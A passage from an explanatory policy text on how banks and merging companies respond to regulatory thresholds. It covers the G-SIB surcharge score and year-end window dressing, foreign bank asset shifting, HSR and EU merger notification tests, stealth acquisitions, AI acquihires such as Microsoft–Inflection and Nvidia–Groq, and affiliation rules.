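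In March 2026 the Council proposed to bring them back. It would designate a company only if regulating the activity could not deal with the risk, and it would again assess how likely the company was to fall into distress (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes a new "off-ramp", in which the Council would first name steps that the company or its regulators could take and allow time for them. This would make it easier for a company to plan how to avoid designation, but the Council would set the terms and could ask for sales like GE Capital's.

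The Council took comments until 14 May 2026 and discussed designations again in July. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has designated no company in over a decade. Companies can't easily structure around a power like this, but they can outlast it, because a single favorable Council vote or court ruling ends a designation.

### The score for global banks

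The Basel Committee scores banks each year on indicators in five categories, each weighted 20 percent.

| Category | Indicators | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities outstanding | 6.67% each |
| Substitutability | Payments; assets held in custody | 6.67% each |
| | Underwriting; trading volume | 3.33% each |
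| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives; securities held for trading or sale; hard-to-value ("Level 3") assets | 6.67% each |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | 10% each |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. It then multiplies the share by the weight, adds up the results and expresses the sum in basis points, or ten-thousandths:

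score = 10,000 × Σ (weight × bank's amount / sample total).

A bank with a 2 percent share of every indicator would score 200. A cap on the substitutability category keeps a bank from scoring too highly just because it dominates payments or custody.

A bank is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) if it scores at least 130. It must hold extra common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The surcharge has five buckets: 1 percent for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5 percent from 230 to 329, 2 percent from 330 to 429, 2.5 percent from 430 to 529 and 3.5 percent from 530 up. In the 2025 list, which used data from the end of 2024, Bank of America and the Chinese bank ICBC moved up from the second bucket to the third, and Deutsche Bank moved down from the second to the first,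 according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

Under a k-of-n test such as two-of-three, a company gains nothing by cutting its staff from 900 to 300 if the limit is 250. Under a score, every reduction counts, and a bank can offset a large balance sheet with a small derivatives business. The bank therefore looks for the indicator where a cut lowers its score most for the least money. Because the surcharge rises in steps, lowering the score is worth far more near a step than elsewhere.

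### A bank near the edge of a bucket

A hypothetical bank with a score of 234 is four points inside the second bucket. It has $800 billion of risk-weighted assets and 6 percent of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, which banks trade directly with each other and not on an exchange. The derivatives contribute 40 points to its score (10,000 × 6.67% × 6%).

If the bank cuts its derivatives by 13.4 percent and the other banks don't change theirs, its share falls to 5.24 percent and its derivatives contribute 35 points to its score. The score drops to 229, which is in the first bucket. The surcharge falls from 1.5 to 1 percent and the bank needs $4 billion less common equity. If equity costs five cents a year more per dollar than debt, that saves $200 million a year.

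The bank could have reached the same score by shrinking its whole balance sheet, but it would have had to give up much more. With 3 percent of the sample's total exposures, it would get 60 points for size, and to lose five of those points it would have to shrink by more than 8 percent.

The derivatives indicator is easy to reduce because it measures the notional amount, the sum used to calculate the parties' payments, which normally never changes hands. Suppose a bank pays 3 percent on $1 billion to a clearing house under one interest rate swap and receives 3 percent on $1 billion from it under another, with the same end date. Cancelling both leaves the bank's exposure to interest rates unchanged and cuts its notional amount by $2 billion.

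Each bank's score also depends on what the others do, because the formula uses the sample total. If all the other banks cut their derivatives by 13.4 percent and this one does not, its share rises from 6 to 6.9 percent and it gains almost six points. A bank at 225 with the same derivatives would then move up a bucket without changing anything. The ECB (2023), the euro area's central bank, points out that a relative score creates winners and losers whenever some banks report less than their usual activity.

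American regulators also calculate the surcharge a second way, with fixed parameters in place of the sample total, and apply the higher result. Under this second method, one bank's cuts have no effect on another's score, but ordinary economic growth raises every score. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that growth, not greater systemic importance, has raised American surcharges over time. They write for the Financial Services Forum, the trade group of the largest American banks, which has an interest in lower surcharges, but the same mechanism brings ever smaller real sums under the $10,000 cash report.

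### The evidence for year-end shrinking

The score uses year-end values, and the result stays in force for at least a year. A bank that is smaller on 31 December than on any other day can therefore hold less capital than its usual size would require, which researchers call window dressing.

Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, measured how each indicator changed at American G-SIBs in the fourth quarter, the quarter that determines the surcharge. Over-the-counter derivatives fell by 13.4 percent, a statistically significant change and the figure used in the example above. In the Federal Reserve data that accompany their note, total exposures fell by only 0.8 percent, which is not distinguishable from zero. Assets in custody barely moved, and hard-to-value assets rose by 3.3 percent. The banks cut the indicator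 that is easy to cut rather than shrinking overall.

Any bank may have reasons to reduce its positions in December, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the surcharges caused it. *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (2021), a longer paper by the same researchers, compares G-SIBs with other banks and finds a larger fall at the G-SIBs. The fall also grew after the surcharges began, and interest rate swaps accounted for most of it. Quarterly reporting of the indicators started only after the surcharges did, so those reports alone can't show whether the surcharges caused the pattern.

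In Europe, banks reduce other activities as well as derivatives. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, studied G-SIBs and banks that report their indicators but are not on the list, and asked whether a large capital-markets business makes window dressing easier. The journal version (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) concludes that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end and get lower surcharges as a result. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. A general December lull would not easily explain this pattern, which is what we would expect if banks weigh the benefit of a lower surcharge against the difficulty of shrinking.

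A quarterly reconstruction of the scores of 166 large EU banks from 2014 to 2020 shows large, regular drops at year-end. Without these drops, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter treatment, three by joining the list and ten by moving to a higher bucket.

The best estimate of how much the G-SIB rules contribute to the year-end fall in notional derivatives comes from a 2024 Basel Committee working paper by Naylor, Corrias and Welz. They attribute about half of the fall to the rules. That half is €30 trillion, or around 5 percent of global activity.

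The Financial Services Forum disputes the American evidence. Using data from 2018 to 2023, it finds no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" for systematic window dressing, though that is a high standard of proof, and points to economic forces that affect all banks. Ordinary seasonal forces surely explain part of the fall, as Naylor and colleagues also find, but they don't explain why it is larger at banks that pay a surcharge. The Forum has a better case against the claim that American banks dress their whole balance sheets, since the 2020 figures don't show this.

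### Lasting reductions and temporary ones

The surcharge exists partly to make banks smaller and simpler, so a lower score is often a good result. Berry and colleagues note that a bank that lowers its indicators may become less dangerous but may also offer less of some service its customers need. If a bank sells its foreign branches because the surcharge makes them unprofitable, its failure would do less damage all year, not only in December. That is what regulators wanted, even if the bank sold the branches only to move down a bucket.

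A reduction that lasts only for the reporting date brings no such benefit. The bank is as important as before for nearly the whole year and has less capital to absorb losses. Banks also withdraw services from each other all at once in late December, which Behn and colleagues warn may disturb markets.

The simplest way to tell these apart is to check whether the activity comes back in January, but this doesn't work for cancelled swaps. If a bank cancelled its offsetting contracts every month, its derivatives indicator would stay lower all year, with no rebound and no change in the bank's interest rate risk. The problem there is the use of notional amount as the metric, and changing the date or period of measurement would not fix it.

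### Averages instead of year-end values

In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report their indicators as averages over the year. To see how much difference this would make, suppose the bank in the example keeps its derivatives 13.4 percent lower for the last four weeks of December and then lets them return to their earlier level.

| How the indicator is measured | Score | Bucket |
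|---|---|---|
| Without any reduction | 234 | Second |
| Value on 31 December | 229 | First |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 233 | Second |
| Average of all days in the year | 234 | Second |

Averaging four quarter-ends removes about three quarters of the gain from cutting derivatives only at year-end, but a bank can still get the full five-point reduction by cutting them for a few days in March, June, September and December. Daily averages prevent this, because the bank would have to stay smaller all year to get the same reduction, and it would then deserve the lower score.

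Computing averages costs banks money because, although they already prepare a balance sheet, they may need new systems to record every indicator daily. The 2024 consultation offered options that would apply the change to fewer banks. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing, together with a consultation on the whole method. According to Walker (2026), a higher reporting threshold of €350 billion, again a single number that decides which banks must supply the data, could spare 24 banks from reporting, which would cut the additional reporting pool by 60 percent.

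The Federal Reserve proposed new surcharge rules on 19 March 2026. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the indicators would move from values on one date to averages, and a recalibration would lower the average surcharge from 2.7 to about 2.3 percent, or by $23 billion. Averaging would therefore remove one way for American banks to reduce their surcharge, while the recalibration would lower it. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she expected the rule to be final shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Fed is also working on a plan to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years.

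Averaging leaves the steps between buckets in place, so a bank just above a step can still save $4 billion of capital by staying slightly smaller all year. Regulators could remove the steps by letting the surcharge rise evenly, at half a percentage point per hundred points of score. Lowering its score by five points would then save the bank about $200 million of capital instead of $4 billion. Every bank would have a small incentive to lower its score, whatever that score was.

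### Moving assets into branches

Some banks have lowered the figures used in these tests without shrinking, by moving assets from one office to another. A foreign bank can work in the United States through a subsidiary, which is a separate American company with its own capital, or a branch, which is legally part of the foreign parent. Before 2016, some foreign banks ran large American securities businesses without an American holding company for the Federal Reserve to supervise.

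The intermediate holding company rule changed that. A foreign bank has to put its American subsidiaries under one holding company, subject to US capital requirements, if it has

more than $50 billion of assets worldwide and at least $50 billion of US assets outside its branches,

as the Federal Reserve's *Foreign banks’ asset reallocation* (2021) sets out. Any bank with $50 billion in American subsidiaries has about as much worldwide, so the first criterion does almost no work. The second leaves branches out, and there lies the opening. Suppose a bank has $60 billion in its American subsidiaries and $40 billion in its New York branch. If it transfers $15 billion of loans from a subsidiary to the branch, it still has $100 billion in the United States, but only $45 billion of it counts.

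In *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Kreicher and McCauley found that foreign banks cut their total assets and moved assets from subsidiaries to branches, including offshore ones. The cuts may have lowered risk in the United States, and they did not reduce the banks' ability to trade American corporate and agency bonds, which had been a worry. The transfers kept the business running but changed the capital rules that applied to it.

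Kreicher and McCauley used aggregate trends, which can't easily show whether the rule caused the change. The Federal Reserve note therefore compares foreign banks that had to create a new structure with those that already had an American bank holding company, for which the rule changed little. Any shift that appears only in the first group is more likely to come from the rule.

Moving assets to a branch is only partly avoidance, because the whole parent bank's capital stands behind the branch and the parent's home supervisor oversees that capital. But the American authorities wanted capital inside the United States that a parent in trouble abroad could not withdraw, and moving assets to branches reduced that capital. A bank far above the $50 billion threshold had the same reason to move assets as a bank near it, because US capital requirements apply only to what the holding company owns.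 The exclusion of branches therefore affected both whether a bank needed a holding company and how much of its business the holding company covered.

Counting branch assets along with subsidiary assets would have kept foreign banks from getting under the threshold by moving assets between the two. The Federal Reserve now sorts foreign banks with at least $100 billion of combined US assets into categories of supervision. That total includes branches, so moving assets from a subsidiary to the New York branch does not change it. Assets booked at an offshore branch are harder to catch because the total covers only US assets.

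## Merger notification: staged, small and unusual deals

Merging companies have more freedom than a foreign bank that moves loans from a subsidiary to a branch, because the bank still owns the loans. A buyer and seller choose the price, dates and legal form of their deal, and those choices often determine whether the authorities learn of the deal in advance.

Advance notice matters because a finished merger is hard to undo. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government needed 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court to challenge the deal (Stapp 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires the parties to larger deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing, though it doesn't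 change which mergers are legal.

### The American and European tests

The American test starts with the value of what the buyer will hold in the target once the deal is done. If *V* is that value, the parties must file in 2026 when

*V* > $133.9 million, and (*V* > $535.5 million or the parties are large enough),

as DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds* sets out. The parties are large enough if one has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other of at least $26.8 million, the figures in WilmerHale's *2026 HSR Threshold* (2026). The FTC adjusts all these lines every year for growth in national product. The $133.9 million line began as $50 million in 2001.

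A target that manufactures nothing generally reaches the $26.8 million figure only through its assets, whatever its sales. Patents and trade secrets that a company developed itself mostly don't appear on its balance sheet. The economist Thomas Wollmann points out in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that a target with few other assets can therefore stay outside the test until the price reaches the higher threshold. This doesn't help a start-up with a lot of investors' money in the bank, because cash is an asset.

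The European test ignores the price and looks at turnover. Under Article 1 of the EU Merger Regulation, the parties must notify the European Commission when

combined worldwide turnover > €5 billion, and at least two parties each have EU turnover > €250 million.

A deal that fails this test can still meet a second one, which requires combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion and at least two parties with more than €100 million each in the EU. In each of at least three member states, the parties together must have more than €100 million, and at least two of them must have more than €25 million each. Neither test applies if every party makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Each test is an all-of trigger, and the two together form an any-of trigger. The buyer's turnover includes that of its whole group, but the seller's includes only the part being sold.

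A hypothetical technology company with €60 billion of worldwide turnover, €12 billion of it spread across the EU, is considering two acquisitions. One is an AI start-up with $15 million of assets and $20 million of revenue, €5 million of it from the EU. The other is a loss-making European distributor that sells €300 million of goods a year in several countries.

| Deal | Price | American filing? | EU notification? |
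|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-up | $900 million | Yes, the price alone is enough | No, the target's turnover is too low |
| AI start-up | $500 million | No, the target is too small | No, for the same reason as above |
| Distributor | $100 million | No, the price is too low | Yes |

A turnover test misses young companies at almost any price, because turnover measures past sales and the price reflects what the buyer expects the company to become. But parties can't easily disguise last year's turnover, whereas they negotiate the price between themselves.

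### Prices just below the line

The owners of a company worth $140 million can legally avoid a merger filing by selling it for $133 million. The FTC's rule against avoidance, 16 CFR 801.90, disregards any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and applies the Act to the substance of the deal. Here the substance is a $133 million purchase, which needs no filing whatever the parties intended. The FTC takes this view of shares bought on the open market, and HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, takes the same view of negotiated deals. Wollmann wrote in 2018 that the Act itself forbids manipulating deal values to avoid a filing, but that is right only where the stated value is false.

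In 1991 Sara Lee bought the American and British shoe care assets of Reckitt & Colman, one of its few remaining competitors. Sara Lee already sold about 90 percent of the shoe polish that went through American mass-market retailers. The notification threshold was then $15 million of American assets. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements* (1996) alleged that Sara Lee's negotiators offered only to buy the whole business, always on condition that the American part cost less than $15 million, because they feared a challenge from the authorities. The parties signed two contracts, for $13.1 million of American assets and $12.7 million of British ones. In their own projections, the negotiators had valued the American assets at $17.18 million and the British ones at $10.6 million.

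Those projections put 62 percent of the value in the United States. That share of the $25.8 million Sara Lee finally paid is $16 million, still above the threshold. The government therefore argued mainly about valuation. The rules value assets at their fair market value or the price, whichever is higher, and the government claimed that nobody at Sara Lee had determined the fair market value in good faith. It relied on the purpose test only as an alternative. Sara Lee paid a $3.1 million penalty, a record at the time according to the Department of Justice's *Sara Lee Will Pay Record $3.1 Million Civil Penalty* (1996). The maximum was about $12 million, at $10,000 for each day between the purchase and the end of the belated waiting period. In a separate case, the FTC made the company sell the brand it had bought.

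A seller can also take cash out of the company before the sale. If a business worth $150 million includes $20 million in cash, the owners can pay themselves the cash as a special dividend and sell the rest for $130 million. FTC staff said in 2003 that such dividends never count as avoidance devices, but the FTC has since withdrawn that advice, so the purpose of the dividend now matters.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart looked for the results of such bargaining in American deals from 2001 to 2019. They found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the filing threshold. Such clusters are hard to interpret because deal prices tend to be round numbers. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, the threshold set in 2001, and decided against using this method. But the threshold has changed every year since 2005, usually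 to a figure that isn't round, and the cluster moved with it. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kepler and colleagues also report finding no cluster in hotel and real estate deals, which never need a filing, and none below the *following* year's threshold.

The contract terms may explain why sellers accept a lower price. Deals just under the notification threshold more often kept the target's chief executive in a job, and more often included an earnout, a further payment that depends on how the business does after the sale. If a buyer pays $125 million now and up to $20 million later, the deal's value could fall above or below the threshold, depending on how likely the buyer thinks the later payment is. Deals just under the threshold were also more common between companies in the same industry, especially in the same state and in concentrated industries. After such deals, rivals'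 share prices rose, and so did the prices of products that competing retailers sold. Other causes may explain part of this, but a merger that only made two companies more efficient would not normally help their rivals.

### Purchases in stages

A buyer might try to avoid filing by splitting a deal into several purchases that each fall below the filing threshold. For shares, 16 CFR 801.13 prevents this by adding the shares the buyer already holds to the new purchase. Someone who holds $90 million of a company's shares and wants another $50 million has to file first, because the total of $140 million would be over the threshold. For assets, the rule adds purchases from the same seller during roughly the previous 180 days.

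Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats transactions between the same parties within two years as one, dated to the last. The EU needs this rule because it counts only the turnover of the part sold. Suppose a large company buys a division with €180 million of EU turnover in two halves of €90 million, ten months apart. Neither half reaches the €100 million that the EU's longer turnover test requires, but because the two are treated as one, the Commission reviews the purchase of the whole division if the other criteria hold. To avoid this, the parties must spread the sale over more than two years, and few buyers would want to run half a division that long while the seller keeps the rest.

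Some American buyers had someone else hold shares to avoid the rule that adds earlier holdings to a new purchase. In the 1980s, when the notification threshold was $15 million, an investor would buy shares up to that value and an investment bank would buy more, under an agreement that entitled the investor to buy the bank's shares later and the bank to sell them to the investor. The two did not belong to the same corporate group, so on a literal reading the rule did not add their holdings together. The authorities argued that the bank was the investor's agent, and in 1988 they settled three such cases, including one in which Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000. The British company Beazer, which bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers itself and more through a partnership with two financial institutions, paid $760,000 in 1992.

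In the largest case, the aim was mainly to avoid delay. Toshiba needed the proceeds from selling its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016, which left too little time for a review. That month, it sold all the voting shares to a newly created company for $900. On the same day, it sold Canon one non-voting share and options on the ordinary shares for about $6 billion. Neither sale needed a filing. Canon exercised its options in December, after the authorities had cleared the deal. The authorities considered Canon the owner since March because the new company could neither gain nor lose from the business's performance. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in penalties.

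The FTC held that Toshiba's respectable motive was no defence. Its staff ask whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba got its money in March only because the parties had not waited for a review. A structure chosen for a tax saving would pass, even if it happened to remove the filing duty, because the saving doesn't depend on the filing. This makes the purpose test easier to apply than the one for cash deposits, where investigators had to work out why a shopkeeper deposited $9,500. Merging firms also leave drafts, board papers and emails, and the sums involved justify reading them.

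The test allows genuine staged deals. HSF Kramer considers a sale in two closings lawful if the first falls below the notification threshold, the second happens only after clearance, and the buyer does not pay for the second batch in advance. The FTC applied the same distinction in November 2025, when the drug maker Novo Nordisk offered to pay about $6 billion for a stake in its competitor Metsera before any filing. FTC officials wrote to both companies that the plan resembled Canon's. Pfizer, which already had clearance, acquired Metsera instead.

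### Many small purchases

The rules for staged deals add up purchases from one seller, so they don't cover a buyer that acquires a hundred small companies from a hundred owners. This can matter a great deal where markets are local. Patients who need dialysis several times a week can only use a nearby clinic. A town may have only two clinics, worth $3–5 million each, and a merger between them would create a monopoly despite the deal's small size.

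Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* studies American dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017. About 4,000 clinics changed owners, roughly half of them in deals that needed a filing. When a reported deal would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced the buyer to give up the clinic up to 90 percent of the time. It almost never did so in unreported deals, even when the result was a monopoly. After unreported purchases that raised concentration sharply, survival rates fell 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and hospitalization rates rose 4 points from 64 percent.

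Wollmann estimates that requiring a filing for every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion of benefits, mostly from longer lives, for $10 million of extra work at the agencies. The estimate depends on a model of how clinics compete and leaves out the companies' own filing costs, but those would have to reach roughly $2 billion to offset the benefits. The study does not show that buyers chose small clinics to escape review. Independent clinics are small anyway, and the exemption applies whatever the buyer's motive.

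The broader evidence comes from 2001, when Congress raised the filing line from $15 million to $50 million and notifications fell by 70 percent. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared newly exempt deals with larger deals that still required filing, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Mergers between competitors rose sharply only among the newly exempt deals, whereas a rise caused by the economy or the stock market should have appeared in all four groups. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. The online appendix puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. Recalculating its two estimates of the revenue of the companies bought over ten years gives about $50 billion and $61 billion. The result holds without the largest deals and without software companies.

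Most of these companies made purchases that they would not have attempted if the authorities had been watching, and did so without structuring anything. Bunching cannot reveal these purchases, because a $30 million deal looks the same whether or not fear of a review would once have prevented it. A cluster below the line therefore measures only the deals that companies shrank to fit.

Stapp objects that the study cannot show harm, because it counts two companies as competitors if they share a four-digit industry code, and such codes are often far wider than a real market. Wollmann had conceded that the findings don't settle whether raising the notification threshold was a mistake, since firms and agencies also saved money. Blocked mergers were too rare to show an effect, at 13 a year before 2001 and 9 a year after. The dialysis study answers the first objection for one industry, because it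 observes the actual local markets and the patients, but the question is still open in other industries. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a newer study of the same change, likewise associates it with more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, but finds that the effects differed sharply between goods and services.

Bunching studies also miss deals with unpublished prices. The parties had not published the price in 60 percent of the 123,000 mergers that Wollmann later examined. These mergers became more common after 2001, and those between competitors increased fastest. Listed companies must report their total spending on acquisitions each year, so he could work out many of the missing prices by subtraction. Most were between about $10 million and $100 million, too small to need a filing under the new threshold but often large enough under the old one.

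An aggregation rule for serial buyers would add up a company's purchases in one line of business, whoever the sellers were. Australia, which made notification compulsory in 2026, counts similar businesses that the buyer acquired over the previous three years. To apply such a rule, someone has to decide which businesses are similar, a question that comes up only during the review under the American and European tests.

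### Drug projects and tests based on price

A buyer may want a young company because it has no sales yet. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020) asked whether drug companies buy rivals' unfinished projects in order to stop them. According to the Smith School of Business, they followed more than 35,000 American drug projects over 21 years. Buyers were 23.4 percent less likely to continue projects that overlapped with their own products than projects that did not. The gap was largest where the buyer faced little competition or its patent was far from expiring, as one would expect if it was protecting profits.

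The published version (2021) estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in the sample were of this kind, roughly 50 a year, and that they occur disproportionately just below the filing line. A buyer could also drop a project because it has a better one, but the researchers tested this and rejected it as the main explanation. The clustering also points against it, since a buyer that merely picks the best project has no particular reason to pay just under the line.

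The American threshold is based on price, while Europe's turnover tests exclude a drug or software company with no sales, however much the buyer pays. Facebook's $19 billion purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 did not meet the EU test. The Commission reviewed it only because three member states could have reviewed it themselves and Facebook asked for a single review. Germany and Austria responded in 2017 by adding tests based on deal value.

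Germany's test applies to deals worth more than €400 million, and Austria's to deals worth more than €200 million. Both are all-of triggers. The German one also requires combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, one party with more than €50 million in Germany, and a target with substantial operations there. For the $900 million AI start-up above, the outcome would depend on that last criterion. If the start-up has customers or a laboratory in Germany, the buyer must notify the German authority, even though the Commission has no jurisdiction. "Substantial operations" has no numerical cutoff, so companies can't calculate exactly how to stay below it, but they also can't be sure when it applies.

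### Reviewing deals below the line

American authorities can challenge a merger of any size, even years later. The filing threshold determines only whether the companies must notify them beforehand. In 2020 the FTC ordered Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to list the acquisitions they had made since 2010 without having to report them. Some would have required a filing if the test had counted debt, deferred pay and later milestone payments.

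The EU has no general power of that kind, so the Commission tried to create one from Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. That clause dates from a time when some countries had no merger control of their own. It lets a member state refer a merger to the Commission if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens competition. In March 2021 the Commission began to encourage referrals even of deals that fell below the referring country's own thresholds.

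The Commission soon used this on Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines that was buying Grail, the developer of a cancer blood test. Grail had no sales in Europe, and no member state could review the deal under its own law. France referred it to the Commission, and five other countries joined. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for a decision. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and then fined Illumina €432 million for closing early.

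On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission never had the power to examine Illumina's acquisition of Grail, because a member state can't refer a merger that it could not review itself. The judges reasoned that thresholds exist to let companies work out in advance whether they must notify a deal, and under which law. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. By then Illumina had already separated from Grail, partly because the FTC had also opposed the merger.

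The judgment did not affect national powers, and several member states had given their authorities the right to call in smaller deals. Italy, one of these states, called in Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai and referred it to the Commission, which approved the deal in December 2024. An earlier judgment, *Towercast* (2023), lets national authorities treat a small merger by a dominant company as an abuse of its position. Call-in powers, like other forms of designation, are hard to structure around. Article 1 was meant to give companies a single answer, but a company with customers in ten countries now has to consider how ten authorities might use their discretion.

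### Licences with hiring

AI companies have avoided the tests without changing price or turnover by using what lawyers call an acquihire. A large company takes a non-exclusive licence to a start-up's technology and hires its founders and most of its engineers, but buys no shares. The start-up keeps its name and its money, with a smaller staff. In the United States, this needs no filing at any price. The Act doesn't cover hiring, and FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset because the owner can still license the technology to others.

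The first widely noticed deal of this kind came in March 2024, when Microsoft paid the chatbot developer Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence, and hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, with most of its staff. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, as did Google with Character.AI. In 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence to the technology of Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and hired its chief executive. Meta used a variant in June 2025, when it hired the head of the data company Scale AI and paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in the company. Non-voting shares don't count as voting securities under the American Act.

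European authorities looked through the form of Microsoft's deal and still could not do much with it.

| Authority | Was it a merger? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority, September 2024 | Yes, the team and the licence together were a business | Cleared after a first-stage review |
| European Commission, September 2024 | Yes | No review: Inflection's turnover was too low, and member states withdrew their referrals after the Illumina judgment |
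| German Federal Cartel Office, November 2024 | Yes, and the price was above €400 million | No review: Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany |

Microsoft therefore avoided having to notify the deal in Europe because Inflection had too few sales and too little presence in Germany to meet the numerical criteria, not because of the deal's legal form. A company that copied the deal with a larger target would have to notify it there. Britain could review the merger because its test is looser, and it found no competition problem.

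Nvidia's agreement with Groq in December 2025 was far larger. Groq designs chips for running AI models, a business Nvidia dominates. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, along with its president and core engineers. HSF Kramer puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Either figure is more than thirty times the price above which the size of the parties no longer matters. Groq still runs a cloud service and may license its designs to anyone. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March that licences from Groq are worth much less to others now that the engineers have left, and asked whether Nvidia had chosen the structure to escape antitrust scrutiny.

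HSF Kramer argues that the purpose test doesn't cover these deals. The companies in the earlier cases used agents, paid in full before the review, or rearranged ownership afterwards. Groq's licence involved none of these steps and made a real change. The firm makes an exception for a licence that is non-exclusive only on paper because the start-up dissolves after granting it.

The FTC staff's question about motive would seem to go against Nvidia if it chose a licence for speed, since not filing saves time. But the staff also say that there is no violation unless the substance of the deal is reportable. That depends on whether a licence and a team together amount in substance to the company's assets. The British, German and EU authorities have said they do under their own laws. Under the FTC's long-standing reading of the American Act, neither the licence nor the hiring counts as an acquisition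 of assets when taken separately. The 801.90 cases that HSF Kramer reviews all ended in settlements, and none involved a licence combined with hiring.

American officials have become more suspicious of such deals. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called acquihires a "red flag" in March 2026. In September the *New York Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid scrutiny and had sent the company a formal request for information. A Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. The public record does not establish why Nvidia chose this structure. A buyer may prefer a licence for reasons unrelated to filing, such as avoiding debts, lawsuits and products it does not want.

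## Counting related firms together

If a firm licenses another company's technology and hires its staff instead of merging with it, the two companies remain separate. The opposite tactic, splitting one business among several companies, is older. An aggregation rule prevents firms from avoiding a threshold this way by counting the companies together, but it works only if the authority can tell which companies are related.

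### Four kinds of link

| Link | Example | What the authority has to find out | Usual way past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership share | US sanctions: blocked owners hold 50 percent or more | Who owns the shares, including through other companies and relatives | A stake just under the line |
| Actual control | US small-business programmes | Voting rights, vetoes, contracts, who really decides | Influence that nobody writes down |
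| Acting together | US disclosure rules for large shareholders | Whether there was an agreement | Parallel moves without an agreement |
| Common project or premises | US air permits, UK value added tax | Sites, staff, equipment, customers | Real distance between the parts |

An ownership test is the easiest for firms to apply themselves, since it needs only a list of shareholders and some multiplication. A control test covers more related firms but takes more work to apply. The US Small Business Administration counts companies together when one has the power to control the other. This includes negative control, so a minority shareholder counts as controlling a company if it can veto ordinary decisions.

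In 2020, Congress offered forgivable pandemic loans to businesses with up to 500 employees but waived the affiliation rule, which counts related firms together, for hotels and restaurants. This let large chains qualify. Ruth's Chris, a steakhouse chain with several thousand employees, received $20 million through two subsidiaries and repaid it after a public outcry. The rule still applied to start-ups, whose investors' vetoes could make them affiliates of every other company in the same portfolio and so push them over the limit.

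Tests for whether parties are acting together require proof of an agreement. American securities law requires anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares to disclose the stake, and counts investors who agree to act together as one holder. Under a similar rule for cash deposits, a bank combines same-day deposits when it knows they are for one person.

Tests based on a common project depend on the activity as well as the owners. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds up emissions from plants under common control if they belong to the same industry group and are on adjacent land. Summit Petroleum had a gas plant in Michigan that emitted just under 100 tons a year of certain pollutants, the threshold for a permit. The EPA counted the plant and the company's roughly one hundred surrounding wells as one source because the wells fed the plant. In 2012 a federal appeals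 court rejected this, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical distance and that a working connection between the sites could not substitute for being close together.

### Tax brackets and pension plans

In the late 1960s American companies paid 22 percent tax on their first $25,000 of profit and 48 percent on the rest. Each extra company saved its owners another $6,500 a year. A chain of twenty shops that earned $500,000 paid $233,500 in tax as one company, but $110,000 as twenty companies earning $25,000 each.

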